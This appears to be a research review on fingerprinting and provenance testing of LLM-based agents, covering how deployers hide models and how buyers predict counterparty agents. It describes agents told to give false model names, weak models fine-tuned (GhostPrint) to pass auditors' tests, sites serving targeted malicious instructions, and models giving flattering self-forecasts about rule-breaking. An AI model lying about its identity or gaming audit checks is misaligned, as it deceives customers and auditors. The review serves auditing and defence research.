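Any two models agree on many answers, so a lineage test needs to establish how much agreement to expect without a family link. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, estimate this with control models, which resemble the candidate parent in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. The test has four steps:

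1. Choose random short prompts that have no obvious continuation.
2. Send them to the suspect, the candidate parent and the controls, and record the first token of each reply.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with each of the other models.
4. Report a family link only if the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more than with every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 350. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise less than once in 1,000 tests, so it is statistically significant even after correcting for ten comparisons. Agreement on 380 prompts would not be enough, since a gap of 30 would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

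When the parent is unknown, the test finds the closest of the candidates and controls, then checks whether it is significantly closer than the rest. Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one with 10 pretrained models and 100 derivatives and the other with 57 and 383. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derivatives whose parent the test found.

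| Prompts per model | Precision, 10 pretrained models | Recall, 10 pretrained models | Precision, 57 pretrained models | Recall, 57 pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision falls slightly as the number of prompts rises, because more prompts let the test detect smaller similarities. Some of these similarities are real but come from similar training data. The usual 5% significance level therefore limits only errors due to chance, not the overall share of false parents.

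More prompts also can't help when the suspect model is closer to another model than to its parent. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent was the closest model for 93% of derivatives in the smaller collection and 89% in the larger.

Poorly chosen controls reduce precision much more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on the smaller collection and below 10% on the larger, which included specialised models. If a suspect model writes code and none of the controls do, almost any coding model can look like its parent.

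### Shared mistakes

Unrelated models often give the same right answer, so a shared wrong answer is better evidence that two models are related. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) built a lineage test on this idea in *Stemma: Induced Decision Regions Reveal LLM Provenance*. The test measures how far a suspected derivative has inherited the parent model's decision regions, where a decision region is the set of questions on which a model chooses a given option. The paper is unrelated to Krishna and Jain's *STEMMA*, a study of models' descriptions of themselves.

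The researchers asked the candidate parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, four times each with the options in rotated order. They kept questions on which the parent chose the same wrong option more than half the time and an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, chose it less than half the time. From these they picked 40, favouring mistakes that the parent made most often and the unrelated model rarely made. The suspect then answers all 40 in four rotations, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistakes.

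In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

The main test covered 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models in seven lineages. With the threshold set to accept 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma recognised 87.8% of related ones. The rate was only 14% with random questions and 44% with random questions that the parent got wrong.

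Even at that false-match rate, a buyer who tests an agent against 50 possible parents, one of them correct, should expect 0.88 correct matches and 0.49 false ones.

The format of the questions strongly affected some other methods. A pretrained model normally receives plain text to continue, while a chat model receives text inside markers that show who is speaking. Zhang, Safronov and Martin compared several methods, first using each model's usual format and then using plain text for every model. The table gives the AUC for telling related pairs from unrelated ones.

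| Method | Usual format | Plain text for every model |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| Model provenance testing | 0.556 | 0.988 |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 0.807 |

Model provenance testing worked best on plain text and did little better than guessing in the usual formats. Its AUC was only 0.722 even when the candidate parent was itself a chat model. Someone dealing with a deployed agent can't remove the formatting markers, so the plain-text result has little relevance to them.

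Stemma needs only text from the suspect model, but it also needs the parent model's scores for each answer option, which anyone can get if the parent is open-weight. It still worked well in a separate test that varied system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, recognising 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-match rate. A marketplace could require new agents to answer 160 exam questions, but a seller's agent is unlikely to answer them during a price negotiation.

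A match also doesn't show which model came first, or that either is the other's parent. The test counts a pretrained model and its fine-tune as related in either order, as well as two fine-tunes of the same model.

### More training, merging and distillation

It is unclear how much training would erase these traces. When Tsai and colleagues optimised fingerprints on the parent alone, 80% to 97% survived full fine-tuning and 83% to 100% survived LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Lighter changes may therefore leave slightly more of the fingerprint. The public derivatives of Llama 2 can't settle the question because they differed in data and method as well as in the amount of training.

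Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. A merged model can have two parents, so a test that identifies only one gives an incomplete answer. If all the models that were merged are fine-tunes of the same base model, the result also derives from that base model.

Distillation makes the word "parent" ambiguous. If a developer trains a Mistral model on answers from DeepSeek, the new model's weights come from Mistral, but some of its habits may come from DeepSeek. Zhang, Safronov and Martin classify such a model by the source of its weights. For a buyer, the model that supplied the habits might make the better copy of the counterparty, though none of these studies tested that.

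Stemma's overall result doesn't show how well it handles distilled models. It missed 12 of 98 related pairs, and these could all have been pairs with a distilled model as the suspect, since there were also 12 of those. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that distillation can weaken or erase their fingerprints.

### Finding out that a model has changed

Lineage tests detect resemblance. To conclude that an agent runs on something other than the public version of X, an observer must find a difference too large for that version to produce.

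In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for such differences at the edge of a model's knowledge. They ask the reference model to list obscure numerical facts, question it again under several settings, and keep the facts for which it repeats the same number, even if it is wrong. When they later retested four reference models, each gave its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Common facts separated models less well because most models know them. On even more obscure facts, the reference models repeated their own answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

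The test then counts the suspect's mismatches, k, among its n usable answers and calculates:

p-value = P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

The probability p₀ is a cautious upper estimate of how often the reference model disagrees with its own stored answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 3 of 224 answers changed on a repeat, which gives a p₀ of about 4.4%. At the 5% significance level, a suspect would be classed as a different model only if at least 16 of its answers (7%) were mismatches.

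Using KBF, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions in their main test, including 12 between models of the same family. They had no false alarms in 44 checks of genuine models (16 at first and 28 later), though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. In a separate test with different system prompts and settings, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while four other methods raised between 6 and 29.

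These substitutes were different released models, which should differ more from the reference than a light fine-tune does. A seller's fine-tune might leave nearly all the obscure facts unchanged and pass as plain X. A failed test doesn't prove fine-tuning, since the agent may run on another model. If a lineage test clearly points to X but the KBF test fails, a modified version of X is the more likely explanation.

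System prompts make fine-tuning harder to detect. Parikh cites a rank-based uniformity test that can detect fine-tuning from a model's outputs, but reports that adding a system prompt made the test reject honest models 53% of the time.

### The case of Palmyra X5

Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, presents Palmyra X5 as its own work and hasn't said which model, if any, it started from. Parikh put 96 one-word questions to a panel of models, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B gave the answers most similar to Palmyra X5's. It led the next candidate by 2.3 nats per question, a likelihood ratio of about 10 to 1. Palmyra X5 was also the closest model to Qwen3 235B.

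Two models being each other's nearest neighbour is weak evidence by itself, because this is always true of the closest pair in any collection. How close they are matters more. Bruckner used different questions and found the same pair as close together as two halves of a single model's answers typically are, so I doubt that the likeness is a coincidence.

It still doesn't prove descent. Several histories could produce it:

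- **The same weights:** Palmyra X5 could be Qwen3 235B or a light fine-tune of it.
- **A common parent:** Both could come from an earlier model that wasn't in the comparison.
- **Distillation:** One could have learned from the other's outputs, or both from a third model's.
- **Shared training data:** Two developers could have trained on much of the same text.
- **Added context:** Palmyra X5's high token count suggests hidden text, which may affect its answers. Hidden text alone seems unlikely to create such a close match across two sets of questions.

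According to Writer's report on its next model, Palmyra x6, that model is based on GLM-5.2. This shows that Writer has built on another developer's model at least once, but not what it did for X5. Wang, Xie and colleagues likewise note that similar behaviour in coding agents doesn't establish that the underlying models share weights.

A buyer could still rehearse with Qwen3 235B in place of Palmyra X5, whether or not the two are related, because a rehearsal only requires similar behaviour. But one-word answers are a narrow sample, so the buyer would need to check that the two models also bargain alike. A licensing claim against Writer would need evidence of descent, such as the weights or training records.

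### Three separate conclusions

| Conclusion | Evidence that supports it | What could mislead the observer |
|---|---|---|
| The parent is X | The agent agrees with X more than with X's relatives and suitable controls | A common parent, distillation or shared training data |
| The model is not plain X | The agent differs from X more than X differs from itself across many prompts and hosts | An unusual system prompt or host |
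| The fine-tune caused a particular behaviour | X and the fine-tune behave differently under the same configuration | A difference in instructions, tools or retrieved documents |

An outsider can collect some evidence for the first two conclusions but very little for the third. Suppose a seller's agent never lowers its price by more than two dollars at a time, while the buyer's copy of X often drops by five. The seller may have trained the agent to concede slowly, or may have put one sentence in the system prompt. To find out which, someone with access to the fine-tune would have to run it and X under the same instructions. The cause matters to a buyer who expects to return, because the seller can rewrite a prompt in minutes but needs longer to train a new model.

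### How much a private fine-tune protects

A marketplace that can ask an agent hundreds of questions can probably identify its open-weight parent model even after private fine-tuning, unless the training was heavy or the deployer blocks the questions. A buyer in a single negotiation can't ask that many questions, so it is much less likely to identify the parent.

A buyer that identifies the parent model still can't reproduce what the deployer added. Traces of the parent survive best on subjects far from the new training data. If the deployer trained on negotiations, the agent may still share its parent's mistakes about rivers while making quite different offers. A strong lineage match is therefore poor evidence that the parent will bargain like the agent. Before relying on rehearsals with the parent, the buyer should check whether it would have made the agent's first few offers.

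## How deployers can hide the model, and how well it works

A deployer can hide its agent's model by withholding evidence, so the other party stays unsure, or by supplying false evidence that points to the wrong model. False evidence does more harm to a buyer who plans to rehearse, because an unsure buyer can still bargain without rehearsing. Most of the defences below work well against an observer who doesn't expect them, but much less well once the observer changes its questions or collects new reference profiles with the defence in place.

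Researchers have tested these methods of hiding the model on chat applications, browsing agents, attacking agents and model APIs. No published test appears to cover agents that negotiate a price, so any claim about how well the methods work there is an inference.

### Filtering revealing answers

Blocking a list of known probes achieves little, because an observer can reword them. For *LLMmap*, Pasquini and colleagues therefore tested a filter that flags any of the agent's answers containing part of the model's or vendor's name, or a stock refusal such as "I cannot provide". The application then replaces the flagged answer with either a fixed reply, "I cannot answer that", or the answer of another model picked at random.

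Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The randomly picked models lowered it more than the fixed sentence did, because their answers give LLMmap evidence for the wrong model instead of no evidence.

When the researchers replaced the blocked kinds of question with other kinds, accuracy returned to roughly its original level. They also tried 30 everyday requests drawn at random from a public collection, such as summarising a paragraph or finding synonyms. Each revealed less than a specialised probe, but together they reached 90% accuracy. A deployer can't block requests like these without turning away customers. *AdaptPrint*'s questions are even harder to block, because they concern the agent's own business.

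The filter also interferes with ordinary work. An agent running on Gemini would trigger it by telling a customer that it accepts Google Pay. Filtering more kinds of answers would hide more evidence of the base model, but it would also disrupt more conversations.

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any defence can fully hide a model while keeping it useful. They compare models with operating systems, which outsiders can identify from incidental details such as the order of fields in a network message. Vendors could standardise those details without changing what the system does, but a model's fingerprint is in its answers, so removing it means changing the answers.

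This argument is convincing when the observer can ask unlimited questions, but a buyer in a negotiation can't ask a seller's agent for 30 summaries and synonyms. An agent that discusses only its product and stops after a dozen messages may be harder to identify than a talkative one with a good filter.

### Rewriting the text

A deployer can pass each message through a second model to reword it without changing its meaning. This removes part of the first model's style and adds the second model's own. A buyer who compares the messages with ordinary reference profiles may then identify the second model and rehearse against it, even though it makes none of the seller's decisions.

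The rewriter must not change the first model's decisions. If the first model offers 58 dollars with delivery in three weeks, the rewritten message must make the same offer. Price, timing and the order in which the agent raises its demands therefore remain as evidence of which model it runs on.

Some evidence remains in the text too. Sun and colleagues could still usually identify the model from paraphrased responses, and White and colleagues made up for rewording by pooling conversations.

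An observer can also identify a model by which tools it chooses, without using its text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and counts how often it picks each. With 20 such situations and 50 attempts at each, the test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. It also made no mistakes in a smaller test on 12 models, where random strings replaced the tools' names. The paper doesn't test a rewriter, but one that changes only the text can't affect these counts.

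An observer who suspects rewriting can put each candidate model's text through likely rewriters and store a profile of each result. With 25 candidates and five rewriters, the observer needs 125 profiles instead of 25. Rewriting means the deployer pays for a second model call on every message, waits longer for each reply, and risks garbling a contract term.

### Sending some turns to another model

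A router can send some of an agent's turns to a different model. The observer then sees a mixture:

share of answer a = f × P(a, main model) + (1 − f) × P(a, other model)

Here f is the share of turns that the main model handles. Suppose the main model answers "red" 80% of the time, the other model 50%, and a rival on the observer's list 30%. The observer doesn't know about the router and uses the likelihood score to compare the main model with the rival. The table shows roughly how many answers the observer needs before the odds reach 100 to 1 in favor of the main model.

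| Turns handled by the main model | Agent says "red" | Average evidence per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 0.53 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 72.5% | 0.37 | 13 |
| Half | 65% | 0.20 | 24 |
| A quarter | 57.5% | 0.03 | 147 |

Sending half the turns away from the main model makes identification take almost three times as long. If the main model handles only a fifth of the turns, the average evidence falls just below zero, so collecting more answers no longer helps.

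An observer who suspects a router can add mixtures of models to its list of candidates. One question isn't enough to recognise a mixture, because a single model might also answer "red" 65% of the time. Across many questions, the answers will fit a blend of two profiles better than any one profile. If the router picks one model for each conversation, identification is easier because all the answers in a conversation come from the same model. Such a router doesn't hide the model during a single negotiation, but it does stop the buyer from assuming that it will meet the same model next time.

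Routing can also help a provider hide that it sells one model but serves a cheaper one for some requests. If the cheaper model handles a share s of requests, the gap between the expected and observed answers is s times what it would be if that model handled them all. An auditor then needs roughly 1/s² times as many answers to detect the substitution, which is four times as many if s is one half and 100 times as many if s is one tenth.

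Wang and colleagues measured this by mixing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini. Their test detected the first mixture when GPT-4o served up to 40% of requests but not at 50%, and the second when GPT-5.4 served up to 30% but not at 40%. To pass, a cheating provider would have to serve the genuine model for almost half its requests and give up a similar share of its savings. Their measure, a squared distance, fell about as fast as the proportional rule predicts, so an auditor could detect mixtures with less of the mini model by asking more questions.

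Routing turns between two models makes an honest deployer's agent less consistent. One model may concede a point that the other tries to take back, and if the second model bargains worse, every turn it handles risks a worse deal.

An ensemble runs several models on every turn and combines their answers. Suppose three models answer "red" 80%, 50% and 30% of the time, and the agent goes with the majority. It will say "red" 55% of the time, which matches none of the three models. The combined answers still have a stable fingerprint, so an observer could recognise the agent if it returned. Identifying the three models is harder, because 25 candidates form 2,300 possible groups of three.

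None of the studies discussed here tested an ensemble. It would probably hide its members well, and a buyer would need to know all three models and the voting rule to build a copy. However, it would require three model calls per turn, and voting works much better for short choices, such as whether to accept an offer, than for prose.

### Random delays

Timing was the strongest evidence in the browser tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, so they tried to disrupt it by adding random pauses between an agent's actions. The classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, and longer pauses reduced it further. When they retrained the classifier on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy on all four sets of tasks. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked, how often it followed links and which keys it pressed.

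Random pauses don't fully hide an agent's tempo either, because they average out. If the added pauses are spread evenly between 0 and 5 seconds, the standard deviation of a single pause is about 1.4 seconds, but that of the average of 100 pauses is only 0.14 seconds. If one model is normally a second slower than another, the difference is still easy to see over a long session. The pauses also add about four minutes to the time the agent needs for 100 actions.

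A deployer could instead release actions on a fixed schedule, such as one every ten seconds. That would hide the tempo completely as long as the model always finished in time, but the actions themselves would still be visible. The researchers didn't test this approach.

Delaying replies is easier in a negotiation by message, where an agent can wait ten minutes without annoying anyone. But a buyer learns little about the model from response times, so the seller gains little by hiding them.

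### False names

A deployer can give a model a false name with one line in the system prompt. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues told six models never to reveal their name or maker, and to answer any question about their identity with the name of another real model. None of the three false names they used belonged to the 15 models on file. The six models, running as agents, then attacked the decoy change desk, which requires visitors to name their model and write several documents.

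The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%.

| Evidence used | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing | 81% | 77% |
| Declared name if it is on file, otherwise writing | 100% | 79% |

The instruction made the declared names useless but hardly changed how the models wrote. The last row shows the simple remedy the researchers suggest, which is to believe a name only if the observer has a profile for it.

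That remedy works here because the observer had no profiles for the false names. A deployer who chose a popular model's name would get past it, since the observer probably has a profile for that model. A safer rule would compare the agent's writing with the profile of the model it claims to be, and reject the claim if another model's profile fits much better.

The 77% also comes from favourable conditions. The test covered one service and one task, and the profiles came from the same models using the same service. A buyer whose profiles come from a different kind of conversation should expect lower accuracy.

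### Imitating another model

An agent that behaves like another model is harder to expose than one that only uses that model's name. Wang and colleagues first tried to imitate a model by prompting. They told GPT-4o-mini to act as GPT-4o, then added statistics about GPT-4o's tool choices, and finally added examples of those choices. Their test rejected every version. Adding the examples increased the measured distance from GPT-4o by 28%, and the same approach increased GPT-5.4-mini's distance from GPT-5.4 by 81%.

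These prompts didn't produce convincing imitations, but they evidently changed which tools the smaller models picked. That may have made the agents harder to recognise as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers didn't measure this, because they only tested whether each agent passed as the larger model.

Fine-tuning is a stronger form of imitation. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free*", describe a provider that charges for a strong model and serves a weak one trained to pass the customer's test. Their method, GhostPrint, has three steps:

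1. The provider builds its own version of the test.
2. It uses that version to find questions on which the weak model can already pass for the strong one.
3. It trains the weak model on the strong model's answers to such questions, using LoRA to keep the cost low and preserve the model's other abilities.

Their theory explains why this can work even though a small model can't imitate a large one in everything. It compares one weight matrix of the strong model, W, with the corresponding matrix of the weak model, W′. LoRA adds a correction of rank r, which can change the output in only r independent directions. If r is smaller than the difference in rank between W and W′, some error always remains. On the auditor's questions, however, the best correction achieves:

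average squared error ≤ ‖W − W′‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

The λs are ordered from largest to smallest, and each measures how much the model's internal representations of the questions vary in one direction. If all the questions are alike, a few directions account for nearly all the variation. If 16 directions account for 95% of it, a correction of rank 16 lowers the limit to 5% of its original value. The proof covers a single matrix, not a whole network, so it explains why narrow tests are weak but doesn't predict how often an imitation will pass.

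Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models consistently passed several established tests while remaining useful for ordinary tasks, and that the provider could retrain them when the customer changed its questions. They didn't test frontier-sized models. They also assumed that the provider knows the test's scoring method and the kinds of questions it uses, though not the exact questions. This assumption is reasonable for a published audit, since customers need to know how it works to trust it, but much less reasonable for a buyer who makes up its own questions.

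Wang and colleagues found that this kind of imitation can fail in new situations. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. It passed their test in those 48 but failed in 12 new ones. They tried only one pair of models, and the evidence of failure wasn't overwhelming (p = 0.013), so a better-trained model might have passed. Still, the result supports keeping some test questions private and replacing them regularly.

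Imitation is a serious problem for a buyer because a model can answer the identifying questions like another model and still bargain like itself. The buyer would then rehearse against a model that resembles the agent only on those questions. To guard against this, the buyer can check whether the model it rehearses against would have made the agent's actual offers. To pass that check, the imitator would also have to bargain like the other model, which would make the rehearsal useful again.

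*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, by Nasery and colleagues, concerns ownership marks. A model's owner knows a few secret questions to which its model gives peculiar answers, and uses them to prove that someone else is running a copy. The paper's attacks got past ten such schemes while keeping the model useful. However, a host can defeat a mark by suppressing a few unusual answers, while a buyer trying to identify a model can use anything the agent says or does, so the result is little evidence of how well a deployer can hide from a buyer.

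### The defences compared

| Defence | Evidence it hides | Cost to the deployer | Known counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering answers | Refusals, names and other unusual answers | Blocked or altered answers for real customers | Ordinary questions about the agent's business |
| Rewriting | Part of the wording and layout | A second model call, delay and possible errors in terms | Profiles of rewritten text; prices, tools and other choices |
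| Routing | How consistently the agent follows one profile | Inconsistent conduct, and a weaker model on some turns | More answers; mixtures among the candidates |
| Ensemble | The habits of each member | Several model calls per turn | Profiles of likely combinations (untested) |
| Random delays | Part of the timing | Slower work | Retraining on delayed sessions; the actions themselves |
| False name | What the agent says about itself | Almost nothing, unless the lie comes out | Checking the name against the agent's writing |
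| Imitation by fine-tuning | Answers to expected kinds of question | Training, and access to the model's weights | Private questions; comparison with actual offers |

Most methods of countering these defences require many answers, repeated conversations or examples of the defence at work. A buyer rarely gets these in a single negotiation, so a defence with a known counter may still protect the seller throughout the negotiation.

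### Whether concealment is legitimate

The strongest reason to hide a model is to protect it from attacks designed for it. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe a website that recognises a visiting model and shows it malicious instructions known to work on that model. Other visitors see a normal page, so an auditor who uses a different model won't notice the attack. The site could also serve puzzles that make an expensive model reason at length, which raises its user's bill. Rehearsal is a milder form of targeting, but it can also do the deployer serious harm. *AdaptPrint* adds that providers like to be able to change models without announcing it.

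Customers also have an interest in knowing the model, because otherwise they have trouble judging what the agent can do and whether its price is fair. *AdaptPrint* points out that hiding the model may also hide a licence violation, for example if a company sells a service built on a model released only for non-commercial use. After an attack or a serious error, investigators who can identify the model can link the incident to similar ones.

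Concealment also tends to hinder honest customers more than attackers. An attacker with time and money can ask 30 ordinary questions or retrain a classifier, while an honest customer usually relies on what the agent says. Defenders of concealment can answer that the extra time and money needed still deter attackers who target thousands of agents at once. They can also point out that human negotiators don't explain how they reach their decisions.

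These arguments are better reasons for staying silent than for lying. A buyer who gets no answer knows the model is unidentified and can bargain more carefully or leave, while a buyer who gets a false name may trust the agent with a task that its real model does badly. Imitation for profit is the hardest to defend, because the provider deceives a customer who chose and paid for a particular model, and the deception protects no one from attack.

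## Whether knowing the model is enough to predict its choices

A buyer that has identified the seller's model can run a copy of it to predict the agent's next move. This works only if the copy has the same configuration and inputs as the agent, and if the agent's choice doesn't depend too much on chance. Otherwise, a buyer that is 99% sure of the model may still predict the agent badly.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

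Let q be the probability that the identification is right. Let a be the rate at which a simulation of the right model matches the agent's actual choice, and b the same rate for a wrong model. Then:

predictive accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose that acting on a right prediction gains G compared with playing safe, and acting on a wrong one loses L. Acting on predictions pays on average only if:

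predictive accuracy > L ÷ (G + L)

For example, suppose the buyer can safely settle at 48 dollars. It could instead make a final offer of 46, but if the seller refuses, it has to buy elsewhere for 54. G is then 2 and L is 6, so the buyer should make the final offer only if its predictions of acceptance are right more than 75% of the time. The rates in this table are invented:

| q | a | b | Predictive accuracy | Average result per final offer |
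|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.680 | Loses $0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.698 | Loses $0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.860 | Gains $0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.896 | Gains $1.17 |

Better identification hardly helps here. In the first two rows, raising q by one percentage point adds only a − b, or 0.2 points, to the accuracy, while raising a by one point adds almost a full point. If a is 0.7, the buyer stays below the threshold even with a perfect identification, but if a is 0.9, the buyer needs to be only 62.5% sure of the model to reach it.

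Under good conditions, *q* can already be high. It was about 99% after ten of Yan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and 92.5% after forty of Parikh's one-word questions. A buyer in a single negotiation would have a lower *q*, but *a* is probably the larger problem. None of the studies discussed here measured *a* for an anonymous negotiator, so we have to rely on evidence about its parts.

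An agent that understands the other side can still bargain badly, so the gain G also isn't automatic. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that when agents were required to state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual turns looked more strategic but the final agreements were no more efficient.

### How often an agent repeats its own choice

Even a perfect copy can't predict an agent better than the agent's consistency allows. Suppose a seller's agent accepts a certain offer 70% of the time. A buyer that runs the copy once and predicts the same result will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it runs the copy many times and predicts the more common result, it will be right 70% of the time, and no further knowledge of the model can improve on that. For the prediction accuracy a to reach 0.9, the agent must make its usual choice at least 90% of the time.

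*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in six models. Each model did each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times at a temperature of 1. The tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the model.

The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they gave the tools were less consistent, at 0.69. This second score is the number of details two runs share, divided by the number of distinct details across both. If one run offers 48 dollars with three-week delivery and another offers 50 dollars with the same delivery, they share one of three distinct details and score 0.33. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word.

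In a negotiation, choosing whether to accept, counter or walk away is like choosing a tool, and setting the price is like filling in the details. If the same pattern holds, the buyer should be able to predict the type of move better than the price. The office tasks may understate how consistent prices are, though, because many of the details that differed were trivial, such as the wording of a search.

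Consistency also depended on how clear the task was. The score for details was 0.72 with clear instructions and 0.52 with deliberately vague ones. A seller's agent with an exact pricing rule should therefore be easier to predict than one told only to "get a good deal".

Small differences accumulate over a long exchange. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes customers of a security-testing agent who scanned unchanged code twice and got different numbers of findings. It gives a simple limit on how often two runs can agree throughout:

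P(two runs agree on every decision) ≤ κᴸ

L is the number of decisions, and κ is the highest probability that any one of them comes out the same way in two runs. If κ is 0.95, two runs of 20 decisions will agree on all of them at most 36% of the time. The final results can agree more often than the full sequences of decisions, since two negotiations may both end at 48 dollars after different decisions.

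A buyer can avoid much of this divergence by predicting one move at a time, giving the copy the real transcript after each message and simulating only the next reply. The buyer can't predict how the whole negotiation will end this way, but one wrong prediction doesn't carry over into the next. None of these studies followed an agent's bargaining over dozens of turns, so it is unclear how quickly a copy would diverge from the original.

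### Temperature and random seeds

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs, repeating each test ten times. The variation in the share of tasks solved was never lower at temperature zero, and in one case, for Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. These figures describe overall success, so they don't show how often a particular choice changed. The deployer sets the seller's temperature, and some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set it at all (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

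Most serving software generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that makes them repeatable. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that when a provider and a checker used the same model, settings and seed, more than 98% of their tokens matched. The checker always continued from the provider's actual text, so one mismatch didn't affect the next token. A copy writing freely would continue from its own text, including any mismatches. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, the copy would reproduce a 50-token message exactly only 36% of the time.

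A buyer won't normally know the seller's seed anyway, so its copy can't reproduce the agent's random draws.

### Instructions can matter more than the model

Predictions based on the right model can still be poor if it is given the wrong instructions. In a buying and selling game in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), sellers with an "altruistic" persona won 15% of their games and sold at an average price of 43.6, while sellers with a "competitive" persona won 65% and sold at an average of 56.0. A buyer that rehearsed against the wrong persona could therefore badly misjudge what the seller would accept.

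Instructions about patience also had a strong effect in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of 9,840 negotiations between AI agents. The prompts gave each side a discount factor, a number that sets how much value a deal loses with each round of delay. The discount factors accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. The other 10% came from the models' capability tier, the type of buyer and which side made the first offer.

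This doesn't mean instructions matter nine times as much as the choice of model, because the breakdown doesn't list the provider as a separate factor and the 90% depends on which discount factors the researchers chose to test. Both sides also knew the numbers, whereas a real seller would probably keep its patience secret. Still, a buyer that copies the model but guesses the wrong patience could easily mispredict the price.

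The form of the conversation also affects the outcome. When two copies of GPT-5-mini could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. A buyer that rehearses with prices alone may therefore get different results from one that rehearses with full messages.

Models also differ in how much they react to such changes. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested several small OpenAI models with and without dialogue and market facts. It reports that GPT-4.1-mini kept to a basic strategy unless it had both, and then sometimes made large concessions at the wrong moment, while o4-mini was extremely sensitive to context. A copy of the counterparty's model that has incomplete information might therefore predict its choices fairly well for one model and badly for another. These are older models, so a buyer should test its own candidate models by changing the context and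 measuring how much their offers change.

Even a copy with the right instructions may choose differently if it lacks the seller's private data or fine-tuning.

### Asking a model what it would do

Instead of running many rehearsals, a buyer could ask its copy, "What is the lowest offer you would accept?" This works only if models can predict their own behaviour.

Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this with short tasks in *Looking Inward* (2024). They might ask a model to imagine completing a sentence and name the second character of its answer, then have it complete the sentence separately to check the prediction. They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same examples. The table shows how often two of the models predicted correctly on new tasks.

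| Predicting model | Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the training examples didn't supply. But before this training, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. A buyer who asks an ordinary copy would be relying on that untrained ability.

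The advantage also disappeared on tasks closer to bargaining. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time. Trained models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can internally simulate a word or two but not a long response. They also point out that anyone who wants to know what a model does in a situation can run it.

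More recent models don't seem much better at this. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine small and frontier models, three of them both with and without reasoning. It measured how often each model did things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule, and how that rate varied between situations. It then compared ways of predicting the variation, using a correlation where 1 means the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones and 0 means no such relationship.

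| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's own forecast, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Running the model on similar, invented scenarios | 0.14 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

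The models' forecasts evidently reflected general ideas about AI assistants more than knowledge of themselves. They were also flattering, since models working from a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The tests didn't cover bargaining, but a buyer should be wary if its copy of the model claims it would never walk away from a fair offer.

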